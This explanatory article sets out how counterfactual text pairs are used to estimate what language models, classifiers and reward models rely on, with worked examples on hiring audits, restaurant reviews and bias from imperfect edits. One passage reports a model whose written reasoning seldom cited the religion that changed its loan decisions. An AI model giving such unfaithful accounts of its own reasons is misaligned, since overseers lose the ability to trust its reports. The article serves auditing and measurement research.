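# How imperfect counterfactual data distorts causal estimates of what models rely on

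## Why models are tested with pairs of nearly identical texts

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that a researcher intends to be identical except for one property, such as the gender of the person in a résumé or the sentiment of a film review. Researchers use the word "concept" for a property that people can name and recognise in a text. They run a language model on both texts, subtract one output from the other and average the differences over many pairs. If the texts differ only in the concept, the average shows how far the concept moves the model's output. Real pairs almost always differ in other ways too, so the average also includes the model's response to those differences, and the average alone does not reveal this error.

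### Who uses the estimates

The method comes from field experiments on discrimination, in which economists and sociologists sent employers matched job applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts one of these experiments to language models with few changes. It uses four pairs of fictitious candidates, one Black and one White in each pair, for each of 6,006 real job postings, which makes 24,024 pairs in total.

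The paired texts in a bias audit can differ in more than one way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) completed 2,484 anonymous résumés in several versions with the same work history, education and skills. One candidate appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, "people manager", and again as Mr. Ryan Allen, "technical lead". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. Keita and colleagues deliberately varied the job descriptions along with the names because people tend to describe women and men differently. They then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptors. Where name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. In those cases, attributing the whole gap to them would overstate their effect by a factor of about 1.7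 to 3.

Developers run similar tests on reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality with a single number. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments when training a language model. Some features that raise the score have little to do with quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs and the exclamation mark in "Sure!". The test in *DynaCF* (2026) takes a response that people preferred to another, neutralises its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content, and measures how much its score lead over the other response changes.

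Pairs can also show whether a model's account of its own reasons is true. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, varied one sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the same idea to compute a score, which is high when a model's explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with negligible ones. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call testing with such pairs counterfactual prompting, a term used in many of these papers.

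### Why comparing averages fails

Making pairs is laborious, and there is an obvious shortcut. Take a collection of existing texts, sort them by whether they have the concept, and compare the model's average output on the two piles:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} f(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on text $x_i$, $w_i$ is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it lacks it, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept.

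Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, illustrate the problem using a reward model and the concept of sentiment. The negative texts in a collection might also contain more typos. In an example with invented numbers, the reward model takes 2 points off any text full of typos, and sentiment has no effect on its scores. If 60% of the negative texts and 10% of the positive ones are full of typos, the negative texts lose 1.2 points on average and the positive texts lose 0.2. The naive comparison then shows a one-point advantage for positive sentiment, although the true effect is zero. A larger collection would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

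Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, created the same situation in a controlled experiment. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the classifier learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. But if the two orientations are equally common and the classifier outputs 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal, its average output is 0.9 on green bars and 0.1 on red ones. The naive method would therefore give a colour effect of 0.8.

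Concepts are correlated in ordinary data too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are associated in language models' answers. Comparing long answers with short ones therefore partly compares how sycophantic they are. When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, the naive difference gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their method, which uses pairs.

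### The missing text

The researcher would like to have the same review, by the same writer and with the same typos, but with the opposite sentiment. That text doesn't exist, because the writer wrote only one version. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a patient either took the drug or didn't, and nobody can observe the other outcome.

The problem seems milder with language models. A doctor cannot send a patient back in time, but a researcher can run a model on any text and observe the outcome. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in writing the counterfactual text, because deciding what it should keep and what it should change requires some idea of what causes what.

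A causal graph shows this with arrows from causes to effects. For a model that reads text, arrows run from the concepts to the text and from the text to the model's output, and there may also be arrows among the concepts. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels political articles as positive or negative. Someone suspects that the adjectives drive its decisions. But a columnist's adjectives depend on which politician the column is about, and the politician also affects the rest of the text. The politician is a confounder, a property that influences both the concept under study and the model's output. Articles with glowing adjectives and articles without them will tend to be about different people, so comparing them mixes the two influences. A good pair avoids this by keeping the confounder the same. In the typo example, the writer's temper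 might be a confounder, if angry people write harsher reviews and also make more typos.

A mediator, by contrast, is a property through which the concept acts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) gives a causal graph for CV screening in which gender influences the assessment of a candidate only through things like education and work experience. Whether the second CV in a pair should keep the first one's work experience depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the direct effect of gender or the total effect.

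### The concept effect, worked on one review

The notation for all this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes $do(C=c)$ for setting a concept $C$ to the value $c$, as opposed to merely finding it there. The naive method compares texts in which the concept happened to take one value or the other. The concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced under the name CaCE, compares texts in which something has set it:

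$$\text{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mu(c') - \mu(c), \qquad \text{where}\quad \mu(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(C=v)\right]$$

Here $\mu(v)$ is the model's average output once the concept has been set to $v$, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all texts $X$ that the process behind the data would then produce. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined the counterpart for a single text, the individual concept effect or ICaCE. Let $x$ be a text with the value $c$, and let $u$ be the situation it came from, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. Then

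$$\text{ICaCE}(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),\, U=u\right] - f(x)$$

The average remains because the same evening could be described in more than one way. In practice there is usually a single counterfactual text $\tilde{x}$, and the estimate is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$. The mean of these differences over all pairs estimates the concept effect.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate their data with a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," rated 4 stars out of 5. If the lobster is terrible and nothing else changes, the rating drops to 2, so the individual effect of changing the food from good to bad is −2. Changing only the decor to lousy lowers the rating to 3, an effect of −1, and changing only the waiter to friendly raises it to 5, an effect of +1. If the diner also praises the music, the rating stays at 4, an effect of 0.

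The ratings in this example represent the judgement of human readers, but a classifier can take their place. Its output is usually a score between 0 and 1 for each label, read as the probability that the label applies. If a classifier gives the original review a probability of 0.80 of being positive and the version with terrible lobster 0.30, the individual effect is −0.50. Many researchers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a label applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, the same change is about −2.2. The choice of scale matters most for probabilities near 0 or 1. A step from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large in probability as a step from 0.50 to 0.51, but more than fifteen times larger in log-odds. Rewards are usually on the log-odds scale already, since in the standard formulation the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a judge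 prefers one response to the other.

For their full collection of edited restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues computed average effects on the ratings of human readers and on those of a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These are the changes in stars when one aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human readers | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
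| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and for food and noise they are. But the classifier relied on service about 45% more than people did, and on ambiance about 37% more. Concept effects can reveal such differences, which an accuracy figure can't show. Averaging can still hide individual effects, because those in opposite directions cancel out. In the hiring audit by Keita and colleagues, the average effect was $899, but the effect on a single résumé could be in either direction.

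### Two neighbouring questions

In a separate line of research, on counterfactual explanations, researchers look for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's prediction, such as the least a rejected applicant would have to change to get the loan. The search may settle on any feature that flips the prediction, and it ends when one does. To measure a concept effect, the researcher instead fixes the change in advance and records what happens to the output, even if nothing does. Reber and colleagues stress that the result is an average over many pairs.

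The word "minimal" causes some confusion between the two. For a concept effect, a minimal edit changes the concept and makes no off-target change, meaning no difference beyond the intended one and any consequences the researcher has decided to allow. Such an edit can be long. Changing the gender of the narrator's sister in a four-page letter may mean changing dozens of words, and an edit that stopped after the first "she" would be shorter but worse, because it would leave the sister's gender inconsistent.

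The other related question is what information a model encodes. Researchers often study it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off the model's internal activations. A probe may well recover an applicant's gender from a hiring model, but Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, warn against concluding that the model uses it, because models encode many features and don't use all of them in their decisions. In the coloured-bars experiment, for example, Goyal and colleagues also applied TCAV, a method that scores concepts using directions in a network's internal representation. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, even though the network's predictions did not change with colour.

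### Where the pairs come from

Writing the true counterfactual of a restaurant review would require knowing the entire process that produced the review. Nobody knows that process, so Gat and colleagues speak of counterfactual approximations. Researchers get these approximations from four sources, each with its own characteristic errors.

People can edit the original by hand. One edit of the lobster review removes the mention of food, leaving "Excellent decor, but rude waiter". This also makes the review shorter, so a model that responds to length will react to that change too.

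A template is a sentence with a slot into which a program inserts one group after another. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found that models misclassified positive and neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the same sentences about other groups. They suspect that this is an artefact of the templates, because American writers seldom state that somebody is White. "White president" is therefore a more unusual phrase than "Black president", so changing the race in a template also changes how unusual the text is.

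Researchers can instruct a language model to change one concept in a text and nothing else. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone naively comparing the two texts would attribute that increase to the first letter.

Finally, matching uses an existing text instead of a newly written one. The text should have the other value of the concept and otherwise be as similar as possible to the original. For the lobster review, the match might be a real review describing bad food, fine decor and a rude waiter. It has the right labels, but a different diner wrote it about a different restaurant, and it might also be three times as long and include a complaint about parking.

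## Deciding what may change along with the concept

Suppose a hiring model scores a woman's CV, and a researcher wants to know what the score would be if she were a man. One edit changes only the name and pronouns. Another also changes the bachelor's degree to a master's, on the assumption that the applicant would have gone further in education as a man. The estimand, which is the exact quantity the researcher wants to recover, determines whether changing the degree is an off-target change or a necessary one.

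### Two effects of gender on one CV

Toker and colleagues published the equations behind their simulated CVs, which makes it possible to calculate both edits. In their causal graph, gender, race and age group influence education. Education and age group influence work experience, and education and experience influence whether the applicant holds certificates. A recruiter's verdict depends on education, experience, certificates and volunteering. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and follows the equation

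$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big)$$

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 3 counts as 3. $R$ and $A$ are code numbers for race and age group, $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and $\varepsilon_E$ is a random term that stands for everything else behind a person's schooling. These are assumptions of a simulation, loosely inspired by American labour statistics. Toker and colleagues do not offer them as a description of the world.

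For a woman with $R=2$, $A=1$ and a random term of 0.2, the sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. The counterfactual sets $G$ to 1 and keeps the same random term. This raises the sum to 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. In the other equations, with plausible values for their random terms, the higher degree then brings longer experience and a certificate, and the verdict changes from "potential hire" to "recommended". The table shows the original CV and the two edits, with invented scores from a hiring model in the last row.

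| | Original | Only gender changes | Consequences change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Woman | Man | Man |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |
| Model's score | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The direct effect of gender is the change in score when gender changes but the qualifications stay the same, here 0.05. The total effect is the change in score when everything that depends on gender changes too, here 0.30. The remaining 0.25 comes from the change in qualifications.

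The direct effect also depends on the level at which qualifications are held fixed. If a woman with the stronger qualifications scored 0.69, being a man would add only 0.01 at that level, compared with 0.05 at the lower one. A pair made from a real CV sets the level, because both versions keep that CV's qualifications.

Gender affects the simulated verdict only through the qualifications, so its direct effect is zero but its total effect is not. Toker and colleagues sum the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts, which gives a score between 0 and 2. They report a score of 0.369 for gender in the simulation and 0.208 for GPT-4o's predictions. The CVs in these pairs can also differ in education and everything that follows from it, so the GPT-4o score doesn't measure its reaction to "he" and "she" alone.

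A company that wants to know whether its model treats equally qualified applicants alike needs the direct effect of gender on scores. Someone who wants to know how gender affects scores by any route needs the total effect, and must justify their assumptions about how gender shapes education and careers. A CV based on wrong assumptions is still fluent and believable, so a person proofreading the pairs is unlikely to notice the error.

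### Which properties to hold fixed

Gat and colleagues use the causal graph to decide which properties an edit should preserve. Confounders must stay fixed under either estimand. In their graph of restaurant reviews, an unobserved state of the world influences food, service, ambiance and noise. A well-run restaurant, for example, may do well on all four. An edit to the service must therefore leave the food unchanged, or the estimate will include the model's response to food.

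Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of properties is sufficient to adjust for if it contains no consequence of the concept and blocks every path between the concept and the output that begins with an arrow into the concept. When the concept is service, Gat and colleagues identify food, ambiance and noise as such a set.

Whether mediators may change along with the concept depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure. For a total effect, they must be free to change, because freezing them removes part of that effect. For a direct effect, the researcher adds them to the variables held fixed.

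Researchers should not hold fixed a common consequence, which is a property that both the concept and some other property influence. The star rating of a restaurant review is an example. In the lobster review, making the rude waiter friendly would raise the rating from 4 stars to 5. To keep it at 4, something else has to get worse, such as the decor. The original review then has a rude waiter and fine decor, while the edited one has a friendly waiter and lousy decor. A model that predicts the rating correctly gives both texts the same output, so service appears to have no effect. Matching reviews by their star rating can produce the same comparison, even though few people would write such an edit on purpose.

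A property's role depends on which concept the researcher changes. Education is a mediator when the researcher changes gender, but it is a confounder when the researcher changes work experience, because in the CV graph it influences experience and also affects the verdict by other routes. A study of several concepts therefore needs a separate list of what may change for each one. Anything the concept does not influence, such as the writer's typos or the applicant's age, stays the same within each pair.

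### Which texts to average over

Once the researcher has settled what a single edit should do, there remains the question of which texts to edit. Reber and colleagues distinguish three averages. Write $X(1)$ for the version of a text that has the concept, $X(0)$ for the version that lacks it, and $W$ for the value that the original text had. Then

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid W=1\right]$$

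$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid W=0\right]$$

$$\text{ATE} = p\cdot\text{ATT} + (1-p)\cdot\text{ATU}$$

where $p$ is the share of texts that have the concept. The abbreviations come from medicine: ATE is the average treatment effect, ATT the effect on the treated and ATU the effect on the untreated. For helpfulness in a reward model, the ATT is the average reward that helpful answers would lose if they became unhelpful. The ATU is the average reward that unhelpful answers would gain if they became helpful.

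An invented example shows how much the ATT, ATU and ATE can differ. Suppose good food raises a classifier's score by 0.70 when the service is also good, but by only 0.20 when the service is bad. Among reviews that praise the food, 80% describe good service, so the ATT is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60. Among reviews that criticise the food, only 20% describe good service, so the ATU is 0.30. For the same classifier, the ATE is 0.45 if the collection contains equal numbers of both kinds of review, and 0.57 if 90% of the reviews praise the food.

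The ATT and the ATU differ because texts that have a concept also differ in other ways from texts that lack it. Someone who edits only men's CVs into women's has therefore measured the effect for the kinds of CV that men submit, and should say so when reporting it. Flawed edits can add a difference of their own if a rewriter makes different mistakes in each direction. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models might have asymmetric preferences, as people do, but such asymmetry can't explain why the two averages differ. With perfect pairs and a fixed scoring function, changing text A into text B changes the score by the same amount as changing B into A, with the opposite sign.

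### When one concept allows many edits

The instruction "change the gender" rarely specifies a single edit, although the examples so far have assumed that it does. An editor can swap the pronouns, replace the first name, add the word "female" or mention a women's chess club. Epidemiologists call this the problem of compound treatments. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, use the example of preventing obesity. Diet and exercise could both keep someone's weight down but affect their health differently, so "the effect of preventing obesity" has no single value. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) makes the same point about starting to breastfeed, where some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner, and they may or may not also give other milk.

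VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the condition under which the problem disappears. Let $Y_j(a, k)$ be the outcome for individual $j$ when the treatment takes the value $a$ by means of version $k$. Treatment variation irrelevance holds if

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for every individual } j,\ \text{treatment } a \text{ and pair of versions } k, k'$$

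For a language model, $j$ is a text, $a$ is the value of the concept, $k$ is the wording that expresses it and $Y$ is the model's output. The condition may hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, a medical model might give the same diagnosis whether the pronouns or the name is swapped, but assign that diagnosis a different probability in each case.

VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes a related test. An intervention is well defined for a given outcome and population if each individual has a unique value of the outcome under it, or a unique distribution of values. Because the test allows distributions, an intervention can be well defined even though many language models give varying answers to the same prompt, but leaving the wording unspecified can make it ill-defined.

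Yang and colleagues argue that every textual edit of a concept is a compound treatment, because a concept can reach the model only through particular words. The edit may still be well defined. "Replace *he* with *she* in these records" describes a single intervention, and its effect on the output is a fact. The problem is interpreting that effect as the effect of gender. Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the work of VanderWeele and Hernán.

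Researchers can specify the intervention further. In a study of surgery, they can treat an operation by each surgeon as a separate treatment. In a study of text, they can state that they are measuring the effect of first names, or of pronouns. Reber and colleagues make a similar point about instructions to a rewriter, noting that "more helpful" leaves the concept vaguer than "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification". A more specific intervention supports a narrower conclusion. VanderWeele and Hernán also warn that medical records may not show which surgeon operated, but researchers who make their own pairs can store every wording.

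A researcher can signal gender in several ways, such as names, pronouns and explicit statements. If these all move the output by about the same amount, the researcher has some reason to speak of an effect of gender. If they don't, the reported result should include the spread between them. Assigning wordings to texts at random makes the comparison between wordings a proper experiment. Otherwise, texts of one kind might all receive the same wording.

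**Researchers can define the effect as an average over versions.** VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the effect of surgery averaged over the surgeons who might operate. A health authority comparing surgery with radiation needs a similar average, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation. But the average depends on how often each version occurs. If pronouns raise a model's score by 0.01, names by 0.03 and explicit statements by 0.08, the average with equal weights is 0.04. If real applicants reveal their gender in these ways in 70%, 25% and 5% of cases, the average is about 0.02.

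With texts, averaging is the easiest remedy to adopt by accident. A researcher who tells a language model to "make the applicant male" and averages the results has averaged over the wordings that model tends to produce, and real applicants may not write that way. Hernán and VanderWeele discuss this problem in medicine as one of transportability. An effect estimated in one population may be a poor guide to decisions in another where the mix of treatment versions is different.

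### What a reader infers from a single word

Even when two texts differ in exactly one word, comparing them can involve more than one property, because readers draw conclusions about things the text leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments that vary one detail of a hypothetical scenario. Describing a country as a democracy changed what respondents believed about its location, so any difference in their willingness to attack it could come from those beliefs. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about every background feature that the researcher did not mean to vary.

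Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways to achieve this. Encouraging respondents to think about the scenario abstractly did not work. Specifying background details helped with those details and closely correlated ones, but not with others. Describing a natural experiment, in which the country became a democracy almost by chance, could reduce the imbalance on all background details, but it created other problems.

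Changing one concept in a counterfactual pair can change what a model infers about others. If a CV gives no dates, changing the applicant's gender may shift the model's output because men and women tended to have careers of different lengths in its training data. Stating that the applicant has nine years of experience makes this less likely. Researchers can also check for it by asking the model to estimate the applicant's career length from each version. First names have particularly many associations, including age and social class.

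An unstated association is an error only for some estimands. A researcher who wants to know whether two applicants with the same CV would get different scores should count the association as part of the effect, since it is one way the model disadvantages someone. A researcher who wants to isolate the response to gender among applicants whom the model would credit with equal experience has to remove it. Both quantities are commonly called the "direct effect", which is a good reason to describe them in full.

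### Whether race can change on its own

Race makes all of these problems harder, and some scholars think the method cannot be applied to it. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Sen and Wasow (2016) respond to an old worry in statistics, that nobody can estimate the effect of something immutable. They argue that race is a bundle of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and religion, and that a study can often vary one of them. They recommend either exposing decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name on a CV, or studying an element that varies among members of the same group. In the vocabulary of compound treatments, both designs specify the intervention further.

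Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, considers the worry about manipulation misplaced, because the counterfactual test would rest on a mistake even if someone could change a person's race at will. The test requires a clearly defined treatment applied to otherwise identical people, and race can meet that requirement only if it is reduced to its outward signs, such as skin colour. On the view that race is a social category, those signs matter because of the social relations and meanings attached to them, so isolating a sign from those relations removes what made it racial. Kohler-Hausmann adds that the word "discrimination" both describes and condemns, so no measured difference can establish it without an argument about why the treatment is wrong.

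Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, raise a related objection to causal graphs. Drawing an arrow from gender to education assumes that gender is separate from its effects. They argue that many of these "effects" are part of what being a woman or a man consists of in a given society. If so, we can't distinguish the concept from its mediators, or total effects from direct effects.

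One reply is to treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the treatment, since an experimenter can vary it while the race of the person being judged stays the same. Greiner and Rubin (2011) had already proposed this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. Weinberger (2022), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that many experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself.

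The reply works for the narrow claim. A language model that screens CVs receives only text, so the effect of replacing one name with another is well defined whatever race turns out to be. The objection still applies to broader conclusions. If a CV lists a historically Black college and the researcher changes only the name, it depends on one's view of race whether the edit holds a separate trait fixed or changes only part of the racial information. A model that ignores names but marks down every graduate of such colleges would pass a test based on names, yet a report that "race has no effect" would be false on any ordinary understanding of race. It is safer to name the cue in the result and argue separately about whether the model discriminates.

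### What to write down before making any pairs

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, holds that stating a causal estimand means specifying a contrast between counterfactuals, for a target population, on an appropriate scale. Pairs of texts call for a few more decisions. Researchers should record them in advance, because after seeing the results it is tempting to redefine an awkward off-target change as part of the concept. For an audit of the hiring model, the record might read:

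1. **Contrast:** from a woman to a man, and what counts as gender in a CV. Names, titles and pronouns do; membership of a women's chess club does too.
2. **Effect:** direct, with education, experience and certificates at the values in the original CV. For a total effect, this entry would instead contain the causal graph and the source of each arrow.
3. **Never to hold fixed:** the recruiter's verdict, whether by matching on it or by selecting only CVs from a shortlist.
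4. **Versions:** twenty first names for each gender, assigned at random and weighted equally.
5. **Unstated associations:** part of the effect, including anything that the model's output reflects about careers the CV doesn't describe.
6. **Texts:** all CVs received in one year, edited in both directions, with separate averages for CVs from women and from men.
7. **Scale:** the log-odds of an invitation to interview.

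## How flaws in the pairs become errors in the estimate

Once researchers have chosen the estimand, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how much an off-target change adds to the estimate. In the hiring example, a researcher who wanted the direct effect of gender but let the qualifications change too would report 0.30 instead of 0.05. A new degree is easy to spot, but more often the edited text reads a little better than the original, which is easy to miss.

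### An editor who also polishes

Suppose a model scores texts by this formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{concept} + 0.8 \times \text{polish}$$

The concept counts as 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the true concept effect is 0.5. Polish measures how well written the text is, on a scale where the original texts average 0. An editor changes the concept correctly every time but also tidies the prose, so the edited texts average 0.5 on polish.

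| | Average score with the concept | Average score without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor adds the concept | 0.9 (edited) | 0 (original) | 0.9 |
| Editor removes the concept | 0.5 (original) | 0.4 (edited) | 0.1 |

Adding the concept seems to matter almost twice as much as it really does. Removing it seems to matter very little, because the better prose makes up for most of the loss. With equal numbers of additions and removals, the two errors cancel and the average is 0.5. But if 80% of the pairs are additions, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Researchers often don't choose this mix. If 80% of the texts in a collection lack the concept, and the editor adds it to those and removes it from the rest, 80% of the edits will be additions.

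The general formula is

$$\text{bias} = \beta \times \bar{d}$$

where $\beta$ is the model's sensitivity to the off-target property, meaning the change in score when that property rises by one unit, and $\bar{d}$ is the average off-target difference within pairs. The difference always runs from the version without the concept to the version with it. Here it is +0.5 for additions and −0.5 for removals, so with 80% additions $\bar{d}$ is 0.3 and the bias is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If several properties change at once, each contributes its own product, and the bias is their sum. Some of the products may cancel, so a careless editor can arrive at the right answer by luck.

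Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and social scientists use the same product to estimate the bias from a factor they couldn't observe. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* multiplies the difference in education associated with an unobserved factor by the difference in how common that factor is among children of divorced and undivorced parents. If the factor reduced schooling by half a year and were 20 percentage points more common after a divorce, it would account for a tenth of a year of the difference in schooling.

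The formula above assumes that the score rises linearly with polish. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that doesn't need this assumption. The paper varies a text by strengthening one internal feature of a language model while it writes, which tends to change other features as well. When texts with much of the feature are compared with texts that have little, the error is at most $2L\delta$. $L$ is the most the outcome can change per unit of off-target difference, and $\delta$ is the off-target difference between the two groups that remains after any statistical adjustment. For an editor who only adds the concept, $L$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so the bound allows an error of 0.8, twice the actual error of 0.4.

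Feldman and colleagues also prove that the error is zero if the off-target features have the same distribution in both groups. The editor's pairs meet this condition if they include equal numbers of additions and removals, because half of the texts in each group are then polished. But Feldman and colleagues think the condition may be unrealistic in general.

The same arithmetic can run backwards. For the whole of the 0.74 to be spurious, the versions with the concept would have to be 0.74 / 0.8 ≈ 0.93 points more polished on average, and someone who has read a sample of the pairs can judge whether that is plausible. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, developed a more formal check for studies of how one attribute of a text affects its readers. Such studies have to summarise the rest of the text somehow, and every summary leaves something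 out. Their robustness value is

$$RV = \left|\frac{\hat{\tau}}{\sigma\nu}\right|$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated effect, $\sigma$ grows with the errors in predicting readers' responses, and $\nu$ grows as comparable texts with and without the attribute become harder to find. A higher value means that the summary can omit more before the effect might have the wrong sign.

### Edits that fail to change the concept

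Now suppose the editor leaves polish alone but fails to change the concept in 20% of the pairs. Both texts in each of those pairs get the same score, so the estimate shrinks by a fifth, to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the editor also polishes every edited text, including the failures, polish adds another 0.4 to the estimate from additions, making it 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. That estimate is too large, even though a fifth of the edits didn't change the concept.

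Dividing by the success rate corrects the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 if failures are equally common whatever the size of the effect. But failures may be more common for some effect sizes than for others. If the effect is 0.8 in half of the texts and 0.2 in the other half, and all the failures occur where the effect is large, the estimate falls to 0.34. Dividing by the success rate of 0.8 then raises it only to about 0.43.

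Partial failures are probably more common than complete ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a laptop review that praises a trackpad as "nice and smooth". Replacing one adjective produces "poor and smooth", which still contains praise. If edits like this move the concept only halfway, the estimate will be about half the true effect. In another example, "easy to use" becomes "a bad laptop". That edit makes the review as a whole negative without mentioning ease of use, so the pair doesn't measure the model's response to sentiment about ease of use.

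Demanding very small edits to avoid off-target changes may cause more edits to fail. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether language models could alter an input so that their own prediction changed. On a dataset about incomes, they succeeded 97% of the time, but only 36% when asked for the smallest such change. These figures don't carry over to concept edits, because flipping a prediction is a different task from changing a concept. They still suggest checking the success rate again after tightening an instruction.

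### Off-target changes that depend on the direction of the edit

Equal numbers of additions and removals gave the right answer earlier only because both kinds of edit raised polish by 0.5. If adding the concept raises polish by 0.7 and removing it raises polish by 0.3, additions give an estimate of 1.06 and removals give 0.26. The average is 0.66, so a bias of 0.16 remains even with equal numbers of each.

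The error is harder to detect if the off-target change reverses along with the concept. For example, an editor might polish answers when making them more helpful and make them sloppier when making them less helpful. If polish rises by 0.5 in additions and falls by 0.5 in removals, additions give a difference of 0.9 as before. In removals the score falls from 0.5 to −0.4, also a difference of 0.9. A researcher who compares the two directions as a check will find that they agree exactly, even though the estimate is almost twice the true effect.

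An editor that treats both directions alike can still cause this kind of bias if the originals differ. In an experiment by Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected typos while changing the first letter of film reviews. The researchers had added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, so the corrections helped mainly those reviews. When they compared originals with rewrites, beginning with a vowel therefore appeared to lower the reward, and this false effect grew as they misspelt more words. Rewriting each text twice removed nearly all of this effect.

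### Effects that depend on the off-target property

So far the concept has added 0.5 to the score of every text, polished or not. But its effect may depend on polish, just as the effect of good food depended on the service in an earlier example. We can include this by adding a term of 0.4 × concept × polish to the score. The concept's effect is still 0.5 in the original texts, where polish is 0, but it is 0.7 where polish is 0.5. Additions now give 1.1 and removals give 0.1, for an average of 0.6. That is the correct effect for a collection in which half the texts have a polish of 0.5 and the rest have none, but the researcher wanted the effect for the originals.

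Making both versions equally polished removes the off-target difference within each pair, but the comparison then gives 0.7, which is correct for polished texts and too high for the texts people actually wrote. A researcher whose editor polishes every text therefore needs to check whether the model will be used on polished texts.

### Texts that nobody would write

Some edits produce sentences so odd that the model's behaviour on ordinary texts poorly predicts its response to them. Reber and colleagues found an example in a set of conversations with an assistant, where one answer asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size or perfectly square. After GPT-4o rewrote the answer to be positive and then negative again, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The question had no sentiment to reverse, so it had no correct counterfactual.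 Reber and colleagues looked for such cases and used only datasets in which the concept applied throughout.

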